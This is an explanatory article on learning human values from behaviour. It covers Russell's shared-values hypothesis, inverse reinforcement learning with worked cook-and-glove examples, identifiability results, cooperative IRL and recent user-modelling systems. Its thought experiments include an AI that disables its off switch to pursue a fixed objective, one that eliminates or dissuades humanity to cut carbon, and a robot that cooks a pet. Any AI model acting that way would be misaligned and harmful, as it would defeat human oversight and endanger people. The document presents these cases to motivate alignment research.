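# Learning human values from observed behaviour: the shared-values hypothesis and its critics

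## Why machines might learn values by watching people

Value learning is a family of methods in artificial intelligence (AI) in which a machine infers what people want, mainly from how they behave, instead of relying on a written specification. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has argued for this approach in essays, talks and a book since the mid-2010s. His starting point is that nobody knows how to write human values down completely, and that a capable machine working from an incomplete list could do a great deal of harm.

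People want different things, but they also want many of the same things. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive and uninjured, so a machine that has learned this from a thousand people doesn't have to start from nothing with the next one. The shared-values hypothesis is that people have enough core preferences in common, meaning preferences that nearly everyone has, for a machine to learn human values by observation well enough to be safe and useful.

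Some ordinary words have a narrower meaning here. A preference is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them, whether or not that ranking is moral or wise. A value is whatever a person cares about, from a pet to a principle. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is. The rule can be very short. In backgammon, as Russell explains in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the reward is zero for every move until the game ends, and then a number between −192 and +192 that depends on who won and by how much. A utility function gives a number to a whole outcome, including the future. In Russell's example, a person in a garden gets a small reward from smelling a rose and a small penalty from pricking a finger, but the utility of being in the garden also depends on whether the person is about to get married or go to prison.

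### The specification problem

*What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from an online series on value learning, calls the underlying difficulty the specification problem. This is the problem of defining the behaviour that people would want from an AI system, as opposed to computing it. With unlimited computing power, designers would still have to decide what the system should do.

In the myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turn to gold too. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) reports Russell's use of the story and pairs it with a domestic example. The owner of a household robot asks it for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy any meat. The robot cooks the family's cat, because nobody had told it that the cat mattered more to the family than the protein did.

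Russell's story about a robot that cooks a cat is hypothetical, and he usually tells it for laughs, but it shows how an instruction can cause harm without containing anything false. The owner's instruction left out a fact so obvious that nobody thought to include it.

Adding the missing fact is of limited help, because each addition rules out one harmful method but leaves others available. In Carroll's podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell describes a machine told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. Human activity produces the excess, so the simplest method is to get rid of the humans. The designers then forbid the machine to kill anyone, so it spends decades persuading people that having children is immoral, and humanity dies out.

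Russell adds that the same goal would be perfectly reasonable to give to another human being, who already has the background preferences that the machine lacks. This is why ordinary instructions work. For example, a passenger might ask a driver to take them to the airport, only for them to find that an earthquake has brought down the bridge and the only other road would get them there an hour after the flight has left. A human driver would know to give up without being told.

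Even a complete list of goals would need weights. Russell argues that nobody can include every goal, subgoal and exception in a reward function and also weight them all correctly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). The cat matters more than one dinner, but that doesn't settle whether it matters more than a week of dinners or a child's allergy. Households settle thousands of such questions without ever stating the weights they use. Some preferences have never come up. Russell told Carroll that whole books list human needs, but none records what colour people would like the sky to be, because nobody has yet been able to change it.

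Russell argues that people can know what they want without being able to program it into a machine. Any English speaker can tell "cat" from "cut", for example, but hardly anyone could write down the acoustic rule that separates them. In the same way, people act on their reward function without being able to state it. If that is right, their actions contain information that any specification they wrote would leave out, and a machine might do better to study the actions.

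Learning does not remove the specification problem, however. A reader commenting under *What is ambitious value learning?* pointed out that somebody still has to specify what counts as the human, what to do when the human is inconsistent, and how to choose among the many goals that fit the same actions. Each of those choices can be wrong, just as a written list can. The essay's author, who had set out the idea most exactly, largely agreed, and said in the same discussion that learning a full utility function from behaviour was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

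### How Russell's proposal developed

In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell complained that AI researchers had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function as something supplied from outside the system. When a system makes bad decisions, its builders blame the function and excuse the system. Russell observed that nobody would accept that excuse from a person, because people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as what is true.

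His suggested remedy was a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. In his example, a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances, while a robot with an English owner learns how desirable tea is in all circumstances. Each robot learns about its owner's preferences, which differ from one owner to the next, without acquiring a taste for the drink itself.

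Russell conceded in the essay that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed" and that their values vary by region. He then gave five reasons for optimism, which cover most of what was later debated.

His first reason is the quantity of data. People have written about and filmed an enormous amount of human action and other people's reactions to it, and those reactions show what observers did and did not approve of. His second reason, which is closest to the shared-values hypothesis, is that "to the extent that human values are shared," machines should pool what they learn about them. This claim is conditional, and he does not estimate how far values are shared. Pooling would also only make learning more efficient, by saving each machine from discovering separately that people dislike burns. It does not show that such knowledge would make a machine safe.

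The third reason is that companies have a financial incentive to get this right before they put machines in people's homes. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), Russell argued that one robot that cooked the family cat would put the whole domestic robot industry out of business. That seems plausible for failures that make headlines, but less convincing for slow ones, and Russell's own favourite example, the algorithms that recommend videos, weakens his argument. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, the host Robert Wiblin summarises Russell's account: the algorithms raise viewing time partly by changing what viewers believe and want, and a company that makes money from such an algorithm may not switch it off, even if it is bad for society.

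Fourth, Russell wrote in Edge that learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. He gave no argument for this, and the two tasks differ because nobody can check a machine's guess about a preference by direct observation, the way a forecaster can check a prediction of rain.

Russell's last reason is that a machine could be cautious. It could begin with a very broad prior, meaning the spread of probabilities a learner assigns before seeing any evidence, and it could be averse to risk. It would then consult people at length and study their history and literature before doing anything serious. He later told Carroll that the prior must leave room for every possible structure of human preferences, which he called "a tall order".

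In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell states the hope more boldly. Asked what he meant by AI that is "provably aligned" with human values, he replied that the machine might still miss some details, and people might disagree about others, but if it had "got the basics right", one should be able to show that it could not do much harm. Where values conflict, he suggested, machines might err on the side of doing nothing, though he thought that could be difficult. He also said that a household robot would need a good cross-section of human values to avoid doing stupid things. He questioned his own position too, asking whether machines need better and better value functions to stay safe as they become more intelligent, and said he did not know.

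By 2016 he had condensed the proposal into three principles, which he set out in Scientific American:

1. The machine's purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible, and it has no other purpose.
2. The machine is uncertain at the start about what those values are.
3. The machine can learn about them by observing the choices that people make.

Much of the protection comes from the machine's uncertainty about its objective. A machine that is sure of its objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve that objective once switched off. For an unsure machine, someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something people do not want, so it does better by leaving the switch alone. The machine still has to learn what people want by observing them, and Russell acknowledged that this would be difficult. Human actions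 do not always reflect human values, people's values differ, and some people are "just plain evil" and deserve neither help nor imitation. He still expected machines to learn enough about human values to pose no threat to the species, which is a much lower standard than learning those values in full.

Russell's use of the word "values" caused confusion. In an April 2017 talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he said he did not mean "goody-goody values", only whatever a person would prefer their life to be like. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he switched to "preferences". He explained the change in a passage that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. Critics had asked whose values he meant to install and what gave him the right to choose them. Russell attributed the confusion to two meanings of "value". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas,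 while in economics and AI, value is roughly how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise". He meant the second, and "preferences" expressed it with fewer moral connotations.

Russell presents the new word as a clarification, and mostly it is, but two of his positions changed with it. In 2015 he told Quanta Magazine that "we will have to build in these value functions". The book describes putting values in as the mistake to avoid, because getting them right is so difficult. The third principle also became stricter. The 2016 version required a machine to be able to learn from people's choices, but left open what else it might learn from. In the 2019 wording, which Wiblin reads out in the 80,000 Hours interview, human behaviour is "the ultimate source of information about human preferences", which leaves no more basic source to correct the error if behaviour misleads.

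Russell makes the stronger principle easier to accept by defining its two key terms, preferences and behaviour, very broadly. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines preferences as rankings of lotteries over complete futures, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each. It counts requests, commands, permission, inaction, the objects people make and the institutions they live under as behaviour. A spoken wish is therefore evidence of what the speaker wants, but it has no final authority. Russell would have had a robot ask Midas whether he really wanted his food and relatives turned to gold as well. Counting so much as evidence makes it more plausible that behaviour reveals what people want, but it also makes it harder to say what would count against that claim. The machine also needs some account of how each kind of evidence bears on preference, since a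 law and a midnight snack bear on it differently.

### The hypothesis as an argument

None of these pieces sets out the shared-values hypothesis step by step. The argument below is a reconstruction from what Russell says in them, with the gaps filled so that the conclusion follows.

1. Behaviour carries enough information about what people want.
2. A learner can recognise people's mistakes and inconsistencies and allow for them.
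3. People are alike enough that evidence about many of them informs a model of each.
4. Where preferences conflict, a machine can trade them off acceptably or leave the matter alone.
5. What people prefer is what a machine should serve.
6. Getting the shared core right is enough to prevent grave harm.

*Therefore*, a machine can learn human values by observation well enough to be safe and useful.

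The premises depend on one another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a counterexample to the first, that behaviour is informative enough. Its author values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it, for instance by running away from one. A machine would have to predict that value from other evidence, which the paper calls the value generalization problem. Human values seem complex enough to make such prediction difficult, perhaps intractable at scale, although the paper proposes the basis of a solution. The third premise, that people are alike, helps here because many other people have met scorpions and their reactions are on record. A machine that may generalise from them to the author can predict the value. Likeness doesn't help with values that nobody has had occasion to act on, such as a preference about the colour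 of the sky, because watching more people adds no evidence.

A standard example from chess shows why a machine that learns from behaviour must allow for mistakes. When two people play, one of them usually loses, and Russell points out that the loser did not intend to. A machine that assumed every move reflected what the player wanted would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose. Russell thinks robots will be able to learn from irrational behaviour only with much better models of how people think, so his optimism on this point depends on progress in psychology as much as in computer science.

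Russell has described two different policies for handling conflicts between values. He suggested to Quanta Magazine that robots do nothing where values clash. A year later, in Scientific American, he wanted robots to be sensitive to conflicts and trade-offs among people, which implies weighing one person's wishes against another's. The premise is compatible with either policy, but doing nothing is not always neutral. If one person in a house wants the heating on and another wants it off, a robot that leaves the thermostat alone has sided with one of them.

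Unlike the other premises, the fifth could not be established by any amount of observation. A machine might learn with perfect accuracy that a man wants his neighbour dead, but that would not settle whether it should help him. Russell's remark about evil people shows that he allows exceptions to the premise. His change of vocabulary from "values" to "preferences" also makes it easier to dispute. The claim that a machine should serve human values sounds almost self-evident as long as "values" suggests something admirable, but "preferences" covers whatever people happen to want.

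The final premise sets the standard for the rest. "Enough" in the first premise has no definite meaning until we know how much a machine has to get right. If a machine can avoid disaster by learning only the shared core of human values, then behaviour need only reveal that core, and a mistake about someone's taste in tea does little harm. But if a very capable machine can turn a small error about a remote matter into a catastrophe, every other premise has to meet a far higher standard. Russell raised this concern early, writing in Edge that researchers did not yet understand the extent to which better decision-making might increase the risk from small errors in alignment.

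### Three versions of the claim

People who argue about shared values often mean different claims. The *weak version* is that people have some preferences in common, which makes each person's preferences easier to learn. The *middle version* is that learning these common preferences correctly is enough to keep a machine from doing grave harm, whatever else it gets wrong. The *strong version* is that a single system of values fits everyone, so a machine could learn it once and apply it everywhere.

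Russell holds the weak version. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes a machine that uses what people have in common as a first guess about an individual's preferences. It builds this general prior from novels and other books, which show what characters choose and sometimes why, and then refines it as it learns about a particular person. In his example, it learns that the person is a vegan, then that they voted for Donald Trump, and has to make sense of the combination.

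Russell also leans towards the middle version, with less certainty. He states it most clearly in his remark about getting the basics right, and the article in Scientific American suggests the same view. So does a passage Gardels quotes from the 2019 book, in which Russell writes that the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma, and that machines could resolve most real dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe. He expects researchers to be able to show that this version holds, but nobody had done so when he wrote, and his open question about more intelligent machines is about this version.

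Russell rejects the strong version outright. Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, had written that no one conception of the good life suits all times and peoples, and saw this as a problem for alignment. Russell replied that nobody he knew of in the field believed in a single universal set of values to put into a machine, and that his own proposal is a separate model for each person. Critics who attribute the strong version to him have some grounds for doing so. He told his 2017 audience that the cat-cooking robot had not quite learned "the human value function", which can be misread as meaning that everyone shares one. But showing only that people have different values does not refute his position.

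Most of the disagreement therefore concerns the middle version. The weak version is hard to deny, since any learner gains something from knowing that people generally dislike pain, but it implies little about safety. The kitchen robot in the cat example needs more than general knowledge. It could learn from almost any novel that people grow fond of their pets, but it also needs to know whether this particular cat is a pet, a stray or an unnamed farm cat, which is a fact about one household.

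None of the three versions depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The hypothesis is about what people want. Their wants could overlap even if there were no moral truths, and moral truths would not guarantee any overlap, since people might mostly ignore them. A preference that nearly everyone has may also be a bad one, and being common does not justify it. Russell separates what people want from what is right in his reply to Gardels, where he says that equipping machines with ethics so that they can settle moral dilemmas is a misunderstanding of the goal.

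Learning people's values is also different from copying their behaviour. In the 2017 talk, Russell anticipates the worry that machines would copy people by imagining a passport official who takes bribes to feed a family and send the children to school. A machine that imitated the official would take bribes, whereas one that had learned what the official wanted would help with the school fees. *What is ambitious value learning?* makes the same distinction in terms of performance: imitation can at best match what people do, but a machine that has learned what they care about could do better for them than they do for themselves. To gain that advantage, the machine has to infer from the bribe that the official wants to pay school fees, and the bribe alone is equally consistent with greed.

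## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

The passport official's bribe is hard to interpret, but people face the same difficulty whenever they watch one another, and they usually resolve it without noticing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell describes someone who walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money. An onlooker would see a person getting cash. If the person steps back and repeats the process, the onlooker might suspect them of trying to get round the withdrawal limit. If somebody nearby is filming, the person is obviously acting.

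A person withdrawing money from a cash machine and an actor playing the same scene in a film make the same movements. An onlooker tells them apart by looking at the surroundings and by knowing a good deal about banks and films. The first premise of the shared-values hypothesis is that behaviour carries enough information about what people want. Whether it does depends heavily on what the learner already knows.

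### Working backwards from actions

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a person's behaviour and infers the reward function. To do this, the learner needs a description of the person's world. *States* are the situations the person can be in, and *actions* are what the person can do there. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. A *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. A *policy* is a rule that gives the person's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The learner observes the policy or, more realistically, some stretches of behaviour that follow it.

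The learner then tests candidate reward functions. For each one, it calculates the value of every action in every state, which is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted reward that can follow. It keeps a candidate if the person's actions are sensible given those values. This step needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the person always takes the best action available.

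Nobody manages that, so many later methods assume a noisily rational person, who chooses better options more often than worse ones. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best. The learner combines this rule with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

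P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is the learner's prior. The result is a probability distribution over many reward functions instead of a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir wanted this because a typical problem contains too little information to identify one reward function. In their small four-state example, at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy.

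### A cook and a hot pan

Suppose a cook is about to lift a pan that has a 30% chance of burning a bare hand. The bother of putting on a glove lowers the cook's utility by 1. A machine is comparing hypothesis A, that a burn lowers the cook's utility by 10, with hypothesis B, that a burn doesn't lower it at all. Its model of the cook uses β = 1.

| Hypothesis | Value of using the glove | Value of using a bare hand | P(glove) |
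|---|---|---|---|
| A: a burn costs 10 | −1 | −3 | 0.88 |
| B: a burn costs 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |

The −3 is the negative value of a burn multiplied by its probability. The choice rule then turns values into probabilities. Under A, exp(−1) is 0.368 and exp(−3) is 0.050, so the cook uses the glove with probability 0.368 ÷ 0.418, or 0.88.

The machine initially assigns A and B equal probability. After it observes the cook putting on the glove, the probability of A rises to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. After three such observations, it is 0.97. If the cook had lifted the pan bare-handed the first time, the probability of A would have dropped to 0.14.

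Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner unsure which of several reward functions is right does best, on average, by following the policy that is best for the mean of those functions. After one sighting of the glove, the mean penalty for a burn is 7.7. A 0.3 chance of a burn then gives an expected loss of 2.3, which is worse than the bother of a glove, so a helpful machine should pass the glove. But it should have done so even before it saw anything, because even odds give a mean penalty of 5 and an expected loss of 1.5. Only seeing a bare-handed lift would have changed its decision, by cutting the expected loss to about 0.4. A machine with a sensible prior can therefore behave well on very little observation, which is encouraging for Russell's proposal, although the good behaviour here comes from the prior.

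The 0.97 is also less reliable than it looks. A cook who wears the glove because the restaurant insists on it fits neither hypothesis, yet the machine would assign A a higher probability with each sighting. A cook who wrongly believes that the handle is cool would look like someone who doesn't mind burns. The calculation also treats the three sightings as independent evidence. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the person's policy stays the same over time and that each choice depends only on the current state. If the cook decided on gloves years ago and now wears them out of habit, the second and third sightings add little to the first.

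The answer also depends on β, which the machine cannot observe. A single sighting raises its belief in A above 0.99 if β = 5, but no number of sightings would change that belief if β = 0. Distinguishing a careless cook from one who doesn't mind burns is a separate, harder problem.

### Why perfect rationality does not settle the matter

In one respect, a perfectly rational cook's preferences are harder to infer than those of a cook who sometimes makes mistakes. The rational cook uses the glove whenever 0.3 times the weight they give to avoiding a burn exceeds 1, so whenever that weight is above about 3.3. A cook with a weight of 4 therefore behaves exactly like one with a weight of a million. If cooks occasionally lapse, the frequency of their lapses shows how strong the preference is. With β = 1, a cook with a weight of 4 uses the glove only 55% of the time, compared with 88% for a cook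 with a weight of 10.

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit a perfectly rational agent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities, P_π for someone who follows the policy and P_a for someone who takes action a in every state. I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward that someone following the policy can expect from each state onwards. The inequality therefore means that this person could not gain in any state by switching to action a once and then returning to the policy.

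A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, always passes this test, because every action is then equally good and any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell used the term *degeneracy* for the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the person's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Their method can also favour simple reward functions, which are zero in most states. These are reasonable ways to choose, but they reflect the designer's preferences about explanations, and what people want may not be simple.

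Allowing for noise in the cook's choices solves this particular problem. Under the noisily rational rule, a cook with a reward of zero everywhere would use the glove half the time at any value of β, so a long run of glove use is evidence against indifference.

The learner has to extrapolate to options that a person never faces. Seeing a cook wear gloves to avoid burns doesn't show what the cook would do about a knife, or whether the cook would accept a burn to stop a pan from falling on a child.

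Engineers can often teach a robot a task without working out exactly what its teacher wants. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. A robot's success at a task is therefore poor evidence that it has learned what its teacher wanted.

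In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without appealing to satisfaction. A shopper who buys tea when they could have afforded coffee reveals a preference for tea. If the same shopper later buys coffee when they could have afforded tea, the two purchases violate the theory's basic consistency condition. A learner that assumes people are noisily rational would instead attribute one purchase to chance and conclude that the preference is weak. In the 1960s Sydney Afriat proved that any finite list of purchases that passes a suitable consistency test fits some utility function, and usually it fits a great many. His theorem has to exclude by assumption a shopper who is indifferent to everything, because indifference would fit any purchases, just as a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning.

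The two fields differ in how much they need to learn from the data. For many purposes, an economist needs only the order of a shopper's preferences. A machine that helps in the kitchen has to weigh the sure nuisance of using a glove against the risk of a burn, so it needs to know how much worse the burn would be.

### What new environments reveal

Amin and Singh separate the ambiguity that further observation can remove from a permanent part, which they call *representational*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, changes no decision in any environment, just as it doesn't matter whether money is counted in dollars or cents. They also count the constant reward as representational, since it fits every experiment. The units don't matter for predicting one person's choices, but they do when a machine has to weigh one person's wants against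 another's.

Some of the ambiguity about an agent's rewards is *experimental*, meaning that it can be removed by observing the agent in other environments. In one example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may also be mildly rewarding, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. The agent's behaviour in the original grid fits both explanations. When the experimenter moves some walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In another layout, the agent gives up on x and goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which indicates how the two rewards compare.

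Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can change the agent's environment at will. The experimenter identifies the agent's best and worst states by offering direct choices between states. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds to find where the agent switches. This recovers the whole reward function, apart from its units, to any desired accuracy. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

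They also ran simulations with a weaker experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried got some square's value wrong by more than 5 on average. They report that choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was effective. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch obtained a related result for agents whose choices are partly random. Observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

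Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that has watched a person in only one environment is much worse off. But if the person is noisily rational and the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it, the remaining ambiguity does no harm, because every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order. If the person is perfectly rational, the learner can recover the best policies only if the behaviour shows every action that ties for best, and even then it usually cannot rank the other policies.

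The guarantee fails once the environment changes. Suppose a second cook doesn't mind burns but dislikes touching greasy pans, with a penalty of 3 each time. At the original stove, this cook uses the glove 88% of the time, just as often as the cook who fears burns. If the pan is cold and greasy, the cook who fears burns will usually not use the glove, while the other still will. Skalse and Abate show that after any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows. The same is true of a change in the discount factor.

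An extreme example shows how a slight change can matter so much. Suppose a cook values a burn at −1,000,000 and the thrill of lifting a hot pan bare-handed without getting burned at about 428,567. When the pan burns 30% of the time, a bare-handed lift is worth about −3 on average, so the cook behaves just as hypothesis A predicts. If the chance of a burn falls to 29%, the average rises to about 14,283, and the cook stops using the glove.

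The theorem covers every mathematically possible reward function, including many that no human being has ever had, such as the thrill-seeking cook's. This limits its force against Russell, because a prior could give those functions almost no weight. The cook who dislikes grease is harder to rule out, since people like that exist, and the machine could learn which cook it is helping only from more evidence.

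Skalse and Abate also examine what happens when the behavioural model is wrong, as it always will be with real people. A learner that assumes perfect rationality cannot tolerate any error in the model. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can have the wrong β and still rank all policies correctly in the original environment, but it can tolerate no other error. If it only has to find the best policy, it can tolerate any behaviour in which the best action is the most likely one in every state and no action has zero probability.

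Even a wrong β can lead to bad advice about a new pan. Suppose the cook's real β is 2 but the machine assumes 1. From how often the cook wears gloves, it will estimate the cook's dislike of a burn at 16.7 instead of 10. This error doesn't change its advice about the original pan, but for a pan that burns bare hands only 7% of the time, it will recommend a glove that isn't worth the trouble to the cook.

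Everyday life varies people's circumstances, somewhat as an experimenter would. Cooks handle cold pans as well as hot ones, so a machine that watched for a month would probably distinguish a fear of burns from a dislike of grease. The theorems are therefore a stronger objection to learning from a narrow slice of behaviour than to learning from behaviour in general. But nobody arranges people's lives to be informative, and a helpful machine changes the environment it observed. Once a robot is there to lift the pans, the cook faces different choices from those the robot watched.

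### When the person can teach

In the methods described so far, the machine only watches, but in most homes the person would be glad to help it learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that making coffee efficiently while a robot looks on is a poor way to teach the robot to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and warn it about leaving the pot on the hotplate. The robot might ask what a button does, or make a bad first attempt. Standard IRL doesn't account for these interactions because it assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching.

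"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes learning a person's preferences as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know how likely each value of θ was at the outset, and each sees what the other does. Because they share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone having to program either as a goal. The robot doesn't need to remember the whole history of the game, because there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ.

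A human teaching a robot their preferences can do better by departing from their ordinary behaviour. Suppose the human wants paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the human. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 at the start but gains 4.1 later. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

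Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a robot learning to move around a map, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so in a typical case the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstrator also visited other rewarding areas, and the robot did significantly better on every measure. In another test, teaching worked best when the robot assumed the human was moderately reliable. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing, and one that assumed perfection could not tell many reward functions apart.

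The demonstrators in these experiments were programs, and the best joint strategy assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a code in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a real person could not be programmed to follow one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two ways a robot can misjudge whether a person is teaching. In the first, the person is teaching but the robot takes the actions at face value. In the second, the person is not teaching but the robot treats every action as a lesson. The paper proves that the first mismatch gives better results in any game where both players share the same payoff. A robot making the second mistake would go badly wrong if, for example, it took a forgotten glove for a lesson about burns. It therefore seems safer for robots to assume that people are not teaching unless there is good reason to think they are.

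### Inferring goals from computer use

The mathematics requires a list of states and actions, and nobody can write one for a whole life. Recent systems avoid this problem by using language models, which can describe a person's activity in ordinary sentences. These systems have no explicit reward function and no β, but they provide a way to test whether messy everyday behaviour reveals much about a person.

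Some of this work predicts only what people will do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, collected a month of phone use from 20 people, about 360,000 actions. They trained a model called LongNAP to look up relevant episodes from a person's past and predict the next few actions. A second language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person actually did. About 17% of predictions scored at least 0.5, as did 26% of those in which LongNAP was most confident. That is respectable when the possibilities are almost unlimited, and LongNAP beat the strongest rival method by 39%. But a model can predict actions without any grasp of the motives behind them. One of the paper's illustrations is a user who snoozes an alarm three times. Another snooze is an equally good guess whether the person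 wants to sleep or wants to get up and keeps failing.

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) tried to infer users' motives in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*. Their general user model takes emails or screenshots as input and generates statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. A wedding invitation on the screen supports "is invited to a friend's wedding" with full confidence and "needs to buy or rent a suit" with a confidence of 0.4. As new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them.

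In the first test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including all those in which the system had the highest confidence. In the second, five people let the system watch their screens for five days and rated 79% of its statements as accurate. The researchers describe the confidence levels as well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the statements are true. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. The scores were 0.17 for email and 0.28 for screens. The screen score is poor, since giving every statement 50% confidence would have scored 0.25. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much.

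The accuracy figures also cover many inferences that aren't about preferences. Correctly inferring that someone "is an employee" of a certain company counts as a success, as does inferring that someone "is unhappy with their job", but only the second reveals much about what the person wants. Some errors came from mistaking a person's surroundings for their behaviour. One participant received a phishing email, and the system recorded with high confidence that its subject was one of the participant's interests. In IRL, the learner is at least told which actions are the person's own.

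*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, the most ambitious of these systems, which is built to infer long-term goals. Tempo groups clicks and searches into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into "strivings", a psychologist's term for what a person keeps trying to do in life. Its designers accept that the same behaviour can fit different goals. Someone who compares rents and schools in another city may want a stable home for a growing family or to leave a place where they no longer belong, and more data will not always show which. Tempo therefore asks people to describe their circumstances at the start and lets them correct its conclusions afterwards.

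Fourteen people ran Tempo on their laptops for a week and then rated the strivings it had inferred, before making any corrections. They scored 80% of the strivings positively for accuracy. One participant was astonished that Tempo had identified their sense of purpose. Another objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer." Both this study and the earlier one rely on people judging statements about themselves, and people tend to accept flattering or general descriptions as true of them in particular. Every version the participants compared drew on their own data, so the ratings cannot show how many of the statements would have suited a stranger just as well.

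The comparison between versions of Tempo bears most directly on the first premise. The strivings Tempo inferred were about as accurate without the opening questionnaire (79%) as with it. But when Sapkota and colleagues asked whether a striving reflected the person's priorities and not merely what they happened to do, 87% of strivings got a positive score with the questionnaire and 73% without it. The questionnaire had asked about priorities in work, health, relationships and other parts of life, though not for a list of goals. The result is compatible with Russell's principle, because his broad definition of behaviour includes the answers, but it suggests that a machine learns more about what people want if it asks them as well as watching them.

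## Inconsistent behaviour: telling mistakes from preferences

A questionnaire improved Tempo's picture of people's priorities, but people don't always do what they say they want, and what they want can change from day to day. The second premise of the shared-values hypothesis is that a learner can recognise such mistakes and inconsistencies and allow for them. If a cook who usually wears a glove lifts a hot pan bare-handed, for example, the learner first has to decide whether that was a mistake.

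The cook may have forgotten the glove. The noisily rational choice rule handles random slips like this well, because over many choices they show no pattern that a learner could mistake for a preference.

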